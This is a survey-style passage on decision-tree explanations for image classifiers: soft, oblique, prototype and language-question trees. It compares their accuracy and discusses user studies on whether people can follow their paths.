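In a soft tree, an image goes down both branches of every node, with a different probability for each. The probability of a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path. Frosst and Hinton found that averaging the predictions of all the leaves was slightly more accurate than using the most probable leaf alone. But the average depends on every filter, and a tree of depth eight has 255 of them. They therefore use the most probable leaf, so only the eight filters on its path need explaining.

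Those eight explain the prediction better when the nodes are more decisive. If each node on the path gives its branch a probability of 0.99, the leaf has a probability of 0.92, but at 0.9 per node this falls to 0.43. When the leaf's probability is above one half, no other leaf can be more probable, so the path alone determines the prediction. If it is below one half, another leaf could have been more probable, and the reason it wasn't may lie in filters that aren't on the path.

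The most probable leaf can even lie on a branch to which a node gives the lower probability. Suppose the root sends an image left with probability 0.55, and the next node on the left splits that probability evenly between two leaves, giving each 0.275. If the node on the right gives all of its probability to one leaf, that leaf gets 0.45 and is the most probable.

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán, in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, call soft trees black boxes because every input passes through every node. They add that forcing each node to choose one branch after training makes the tree considerably less accurate. The bird classifier discussed later is an exception, but anyone who presents a single path from a soft tree should report how often that path gives the same answer as the whole tree.

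### Heat maps for the nodes

When the nodes take their input from a neural network, there is no single filter to draw. The node-by-node heat maps in *Visualizing the decision-making process in deep neural decision forest* take its place. If $s$ is the probability that a node sends the image left, its map shows

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_j}$$

for each pixel $j$.

On MNIST, the nodes were nearly always decisive, and most of the example images reached the end of their path with a probability close to 1. On colour photographs, the tree mistook a dog for a bird when the routing was uncertain. A low path probability could therefore serve as a warning, though a few examples don't establish how reliable it is.

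The maps are harder to interpret when the nodes are decisive. The probability comes from the same function $\sigma$, so the derivative contains the factor $s(1-s)$. At $s=0.999$, this factor is about 0.001, and almost no small change to the image would affect the route. The map still has bright spots after its colours are rescaled for display, but they show only which pixels matter most among many that barely matter. Frosst and Hinton's filters don't have this problem because they are the weights used in the test.

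The MNIST results show how much accuracy the richer tests bring:

| What each node tests | Tests on a path | Accuracy on MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel (Bai and colleagues' ordinary tree) | 11.5 or more on average | 87.55% |
| One pixel, distilled from LeNet-5 | 11.3 or more on average | 88.57% |
| Weighted sum of all pixels | 8 | 94.45% |
| Weighted sum of all pixels, distilled from a network | 8 | 96.76% |
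| Output of a neural network | 9 | 99.3% |

The averages for single pixels count every leaf equally. The model in the last row uses all the leaves, so the path shown is only part of the calculation. Distillation helps the soft tree by more than two percentage points and the single-pixel tree by only one. Bai and colleagues' tree probably can't combine pixels in enough ways to benefit much from distillation.

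Filters help on some datasets more than others. On Connect Four positions, Frosst and Hinton's distilled tree was right 80.6 percent of the time with at most 256 paths, compared with 71.7 percent for Bai and colleagues' ordinary tree, which had 9,073. The distilled tree's first filter separated games with pieces mostly at the edges of the board from games with pieces in the centre. But on LETTER, whose features are measurements of printed letters, the distilled soft tree's accuracy was only 81.0 percent, compared with 85.7 percent for the ordinary tree. The ordinary tree was larger, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Still, weighted sums seem most useful where single features mean little, as with pixels.

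### One path for each class

A tree can test weighted sums and still send each input down a single path. In an *oblique* tree, each node computes a weighted sum of the features and sends the input one way if the sum is at least zero and the other way if not. In a *sparse* oblique tree, most of the weights are zero, so each node uses only some of the features.

Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2024), in *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, grew such trees on the internal features of a neural network. They took VGG16, a network for photographs, and kept the layers that turn an image into 8,192 numbers. They then trained a tree to replace the remaining layers, which turn those numbers into a class. The training minimises

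$$\sum_{n} L\bigl(y_n,T(z_n)\bigr)+\lambda\sum_{i}\lVert w_i\rVert_1 ,$$

where $z_n$ is the list of features for image $n$, $T(z_n)$ is the tree's prediction and $L$ measures its error against the target class $y_n$. The second term adds up the sizes of all the weights, and a larger $\lambda$ pushes more of them to zero.

The algorithm improves one node at a time:

1. Start with a complete tree of a chosen depth and random weights.
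2. Take a node near the bottom and hold the rest of the tree fixed. For each training image that reaches it, work out which branch would lead to the better prediction.
3. Fit a sparse weighted sum that sends as many of those images as possible down their better branch.
4. Move up the tree until every node has had its turn, then start again from the bottom.
5. When the results stop improving, delete any node whose weights are all zero.

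Unlike the greedy procedure, this one revisits early choices after the later ones have changed. On photographs from 16 classes, it produced very small trees:

| Classifier on the 8,192 features | Leaves | Features used | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own layers | – | 8,192 | 6.79% |
| Larger tree | 20 | 1,366 | 7.90% |
| Smaller tree | 16 | 408 | 9.56% |

The smaller tree has one leaf, and so one path, for each class. Its paths have two to five tests, with an average of 4.4. Bai and colleagues complained that a class has too many paths for any one of them to be informative, and this tree removes that problem.

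This creates the opposite problem. Every image that the tree classifies as a bald eagle takes the same path, so anyone who knows the prediction already knows the path. The path now explains what the tree counts as a bald eagle in general, but it contains nothing about the particular photograph. Only the feature values that led to each turn are specific to the photograph, and nobody can interpret them.

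Each of the 8,192 features is the output of one unit in the network, and none has a name. Hada and colleagues draw a node's weights as a 91-by-91 square of coloured dots, but the order of the features is arbitrary, so the pattern looks random. The reader has much the same problem with ISOLET, where a test refers to "feature 412" and nobody knows what it measures. The 15 nodes also use at least 27 features each on average.

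A person can read how the tree groups the classes. One branch holds warplanes, airliners, school buses, fire engines and sports cars. Another holds container ships, speedboats, killer whales, bald eagles and coral reefs. Hada and colleagues conclude that the grouping reflects the background more than the object, and warn that the network might misclassify an eagle standing on a road.

That may well be right, and it would be a useful discovery. But they describe the first branch as objects often found on roads, which hardly fits a warplane, and "vehicles with wheels" would describe the branch just as well. The tree does form these groups, but the reason given for them is a plausible guess. Pasting eagles onto pictures of roads would test it.

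### Where a node gets its information

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán recover some of the missing meaning by tracing the features back to the image. Each unit in a convolutional layer receives input from a limited region of the image, its *receptive field*. They add up the receptive fields of the features a node uses, with larger weights counting for more, to map where in the image the node gets its information.

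They tried this on Fashion MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing in ten classes, using 400 features from LeNet-5. Their best tree had 12 leaves and a test error of 11.7 percent, about one percentage point worse than the network. An ordinary greedy tree for the same task had 5,567 nodes and an error of 23.4 percent.

One node separates sneakers from a small group of bags using 32 features. Its map is brightest near the top left, where a bag usually has a corner and a shoe has a gap. Drawing the missing corner onto a bag that the network and the tree had both classified as a sneaker made both classify it correctly. This is a good kind of test because it changes the part of the image that the explanation highlights and checks the prediction, but it was done on only one image.

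The map shows where the information comes from but not what pattern the node responds to there. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán acknowledge that the precise meaning of a feature is hard to understand. The map is also coarse, because in the standard LeNet-5 design each of these receptive fields is 16 pixels wide, more than half the width of the image. The path to "sneaker" has only four tests, but together they contain 445 weights.

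### Patches of photographs as tests

Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, build a *prototype tree*, in which every node tests for a *prototype* that the reader can see as a small patch of a training photograph. A node might show a red breast, and an image goes right if it contains something similar and left if it doesn't.

A neural network first turns the image into a 7-by-7 grid, with a list of numbers for each cell. The prototype $p$ is a list of the same length. The node finds the cell $\tilde z$ whose numbers are closest to the prototype's and sends the image right with probability

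$$e^{-\lVert \tilde z-p\rVert} .$$

A distance of 0.1 gives a probability of 0.90, a distance of 2 gives 0.14, and the two branches are equally likely at a distance of about 0.69. After training, each prototype takes on the numbers of the nearest patch in the training photographs, so the patch on display has the same numbers as the test. This hardly changes the predictions because the distance between the prototype and that patch is already close to zero.

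The node searches the whole grid, so it can detect a red breast anywhere in the picture without the extra branches that single-pixel tests would need.

On photographs of 200 bird species, a tree has about 202 prototypes after Nauta and colleagues remove branches whose leaves are nearly undecided. Its paths have three to nine tests, averaging 8.3, and it classifies 82.2 percent of the birds correctly. ProtoPNet, an earlier method that adds up similarities to prototypes without a tree, uses 2,000 prototypes and reaches 79.2 percent. Combining five trees raises the accuracy to 87.2 percent, but the reader then has to look at up to 45 prototypes.

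The trees are soft during training, but a single path represents them well. The most probable path gives the same prediction as the whole tree for 99.9 percent of test images, and always taking the more probable branch does so for 98.7 percent. Using a single path lowers accuracy by at most about 0.1 percentage points.

When a prototype tree has about one leaf per species, images of the same species mostly take the same path, as in the smallest oblique tree. But a prototype tree can also show where each match is in the photograph, so the explanation is still partly specific to that image.

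Some of the tests in Nauta and colleagues' examples have nothing to do with birds. One path to a white-breasted nuthatch tests for a dark tail, a white chest, a blue-grey wing and a patch of sky. Another node uses a green leaf to tell a gray catbird from a black tern, because the terns in the training photographs usually have sky or water behind them. The tree makes this reliance on the background easy to notice, whereas a path of single-pixel tests would not.

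Other tests are harder to understand. A patch can match because of its colour, shape or texture, and the picture doesn't show which. Patches near the root are sometimes unclear, probably because a single patch has to split very different birds into two groups. In a network this deep, the numbers for one cell also depend on much more of the photograph than the patch shown.

### Can people follow the matches?

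In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could use these explanations. They ran 19 studies, each with 50 participants recruited online, and compared prototype trees with ProtoPNet and two kinds of heat map. The participants judged explanations of bird photographs without seeing the species' names, so they couldn't rely on what they knew about birds.

A full path overwhelmed people in the pilot studies, so participants in the main study saw the tree's decisions only up to the last two nodes. They made the last two decisions themselves by judging whether each prototype was present in the photograph, and their answers led to one of four species. For the other methods, they saw four predictions, each with an explanation, and chose the one they thought was correct. In a separate task, they saw a single prediction with its explanation and said whether they believed it.

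| Explanation | Chose the correct species out of four | Believed correct predictions | Believed wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM (heat map) | 71.2% | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet (heat map) | 45.6% | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 54.5% | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| Prototype tree | 33.8% | 66.0% | 62.8% |

In the first column, which covers only images that the model classified correctly, people following the tree did slightly better than the 25 percent expected from guessing. If both judgments were equally hard and independent, a score of 33.8 percent would mean that people agreed with the tree about 58 percent of the time at each node. At that rate, a person would reach the same leaf as the tree after eight nodes about once in 80 attempts. This is only a rough estimate, because the last nodes tend to separate similar species and may be unusually hard.

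Participants had trouble deciding whether a patch matched, not following the tree itself. The same participants answered 86.5 percent of questions about a simple example tree correctly, but people's similarity ratings were almost unrelated to the tree's similarity scores, with a correlation of only 0.06.

The explanations also made wrong predictions look convincing. People believed 62.8 percent of the prototype tree's wrong predictions, nearly the same share as for its correct ones. Kim and colleagues also asked people to pick the first step in the path that they disagreed with, but their answers separated right predictions from wrong ones no better than chance. These participants mostly couldn't find the node responsible for a mistake, although Nauta and colleagues suggest that a path makes this easy.

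### Criticism of the HIVE study

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, argue that the study's questions produce unreliable ratings because people interpret fine-grained rating scales differently. They also object that the study assumed every patch was understandable by itself, used rectangles that can include parts of the image irrelevant to the match, and covered only two prototype methods on one dataset.

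The problem with ratings affects the correlation of 0.06 more than the score of 33.8 percent, which comes from yes-or-no judgments. Davoodi and colleagues also object that the study grouped prototypes by class and hid their scores, but that objection applies mainly to ProtoPNet, because a prototype tree's patches don't belong to particular classes. The tree's participants also had a different task from the others, so the table's first column isn't a fair ranking of the methods.

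Davoodi and colleagues asked simpler questions in their own experiments. People saw two highlighted patches from different methods and chose the better one, both or neither. In another task, they saw two pairs, each with a prototype and the part of a new image that matched it, and chose the pair or pairs in which both parts showed the same thing. The researchers outlined the matching area instead of drawing a rectangle, and used photographs of birds, cars and animals.

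People accepted 89.56 percent of the prototype tree's patches as showing a relevant part of the object, the second-best result of seven methods. But they judged only 34.97 percent of its matches to be similar, and the best method reached just 42.98 percent. The earlier study's main finding therefore still holds despite the criticism. People can usually recognise what a prototype shows, but they often can't see why the network found it in a new image.

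Davoodi and colleagues left prototype trees out of their test of the whole decision process. They considered the earlier study's tasks adequate for trees and noted that it had found the tree structure interpretable. But that finding comes from the simple example tree, and people can understand how a tree works and still not be able to follow the prototype tree.

### Questions in plain language

If people can't tell what a match means, each test could be a question in words. In *MYOPIA*, Mesabah, Elmansoury and colleagues (2026) built trees of such questions and used vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, to answer them. The path is then a list of questions and answers that people can read without training.

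A language model builds the tree from the names of the classes. At each node it proposes several questions and scores them for clarity, visual relevance and how evenly they divide the remaining classes. The highest-scoring question becomes the test, and the process continues until each class has its own leaf. A person then corrects the tree. To classify an image, a vision-language model receives the image with the first question and the permitted answers, and its answer determines the next question. The model receives each question separately, and classification cannot return to an earlier question after a wrong answer.

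The tree for handwritten digits has only eight questions and starts with the number of loops, which is easier to understand than the grey level at pixel 406. However, its accuracy is very low. In the table, "direct" means that the model chose from the list of classes it was given, without using a tree.

| Dataset | Classes | GPT-4o: direct / tree | Qwen-VL Max: direct / tree | LLaMA-3.2 11B: direct / tree |
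|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 10 | 91.5% / 34.6% | 94.4% / 29.3% | 59.3% / 7.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10 | 87.9% / 76.0% | 77.6% / 56.6% | 36.7% / 16.4% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 71.1% / 57.7% | 47.1% / 24.6% | 37.1% / 33.2% |
| MSCOCO (everyday objects) | 90 | 72.8% / 46.7% | 74.8% / 39.7% | 23.8% / 3.7% |

The tree lost in all 12 comparisons. On digits, it did far worse than Bai and colleagues' tree of single pixels. The models that answered the questions are older, and newer ones may do better, but the reasons for the failures are still instructive.

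Errors accumulate along the path. If classifying a digit takes about three questions, a final accuracy of 34.6 percent corresponds to answering each one correctly about 70 percent of the time. When Mesabah and colleagues asked the same questions but gave the models the class name instead of the image, accuracy was 9.5 to 13.8 percentage points higher on average. The models had often learned how a class should look but could not find those properties in the image.

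The software also lost some answers because it couldn't match them to a permitted option. Giving GPT-4o the full list of classes at every node made little difference, with changes between −5 and +4 points in small trials. Questions that divided the classes more evenly tended to get less accurate answers, though the relationship was weak. Dividing the classes evenly keeps paths short, so the shortest explanation may not use the questions a model can answer best.

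The shape of the trees may contribute too. Each digit has exactly one leaf, so every 2 has to follow the same path, but some people write a 2 with a loop at the bottom and others don't. Even a perfectly accurate test for loops would send one kind of 2 down the wrong branch. Bai and colleagues' tree has about 298 paths per digit, partly because handwriting varies.

*Decomposing Visual Classification* (2025) includes a tree of the same kind for classifying animals. One of its last questions is about antlers, with "yes" leading to a deer and "no" to a horse. The question is clear and sounds sensible, but females of most deer species have no antlers. The paper's traffic-sign tree has paths of up to 16 steps, so plain language doesn't guarantee a short list either.

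The advantage of these paths is that their mistakes are easier to see than a mistaken combination of pixels. Each path faithfully records the answers that led to the prediction, and a person can look at the digit, count the loops and see at once that an answer is wrong. The path doesn't explain why the model miscounted the loops.

### Concepts, attributes and superpixels

Other designs keep the neural network's internal features but attach a meaning to them. In *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree*, Mutahar and Miller (2022) extract recurring patterns from a network's features and use them as the inputs to an ordinary decision tree. Each node shows five training images with its pattern highlighted. In one example, the path to a Canada warbler starts with a node whose images all show a yellow body. People found the trees easier to understand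 than a linear model that used the same patterns. Nobody names the patterns in advance, so the reader has to infer what each one means from its five images.

In *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026), a language model suggests phrases that describe the classes, and a vision-language model scores how well each phrase matches an image. Each node in the tree combines the scores of a small set of phrases to choose a branch, and each class has one path. The tree is as accurate as models that combine all the phrases at once.

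A phrase's score can contain information unrelated to the phrase, which the researchers call *information leakage*. For example, a classifier might recognise cats partly by their scores for "body paint" and "doors". With enough phrases, even random ones can give high accuracy. Using fewer phrases at each node reduces the problem, but a node may still not respond to what its label describes. A misleading label does more harm than a missing one, because readers won't read a meaning into "feature 412".

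In *Language Model as Visual Explainer* (Yang and Wang, 2024), a network makes the prediction and the tree only explains it. A language model writes a tree of visual attributes for each class, and software collects example pictures for each attribute. After the network classifies an image, the method displays the attributes from the predicted class's tree whose examples are closest to the image. If the network mistakes a wolf for a dog, the explanation will therefore consist of dog attributes, which may look plausible even though they aren't the path that led to the prediction.

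*Explaining the Predictions of Any Image Classifier via Decision Trees* presents Tree-LIME, which trains a small decision tree to imitate another model around one image. The tree tests *superpixels*, which are connected patches of similar colour. To get training data for the tree, Tree-LIME hides random combinations of patches and records how the original model's output changes. For a photograph of a chameleon, the original model gave a probability of 0.994, and the tree gave 0.991 when three particular patches were present. For a table lamp, the tree was off by 0.048 and a linear imitation by 0.148. The patches are specific to one photograph, so each image needs a new tree.

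Two other designs are meant to keep paths short. *WISE* (2025) grows a separate tree for each class to find the shortest series of concepts that distinguishes that class from the others. *ConceptTree* (2026) uses a tree of concepts to choose a robot's next action, and its rules need fewer concepts than a sparse linear model does.

### Tests for sounds

Prototypes could also suit speech. Nauta and colleagues suggest extending their method to data with characteristic wave patterns, such as sensor readings. For a spoken letter, a prototype could be a short stretch of a recording, and a node could test whether the new recording contains a similar sound anywhere. The reader could play both sounds instead of interpreting a coefficient. Marzano and colleagues' modal trees already test for an interval that meets some condition, but the condition is about the loudness of a frequency band, which means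 less to most people than a sound they can hear.

Recordings might have a similar problem to bird photographs, because a network could match two sounds that seem quite different to a listener. Davoodi and colleagues' experiment could easily be adapted by playing people a prototype and the part of the recording that matched it, then asking whether the two sound alike.
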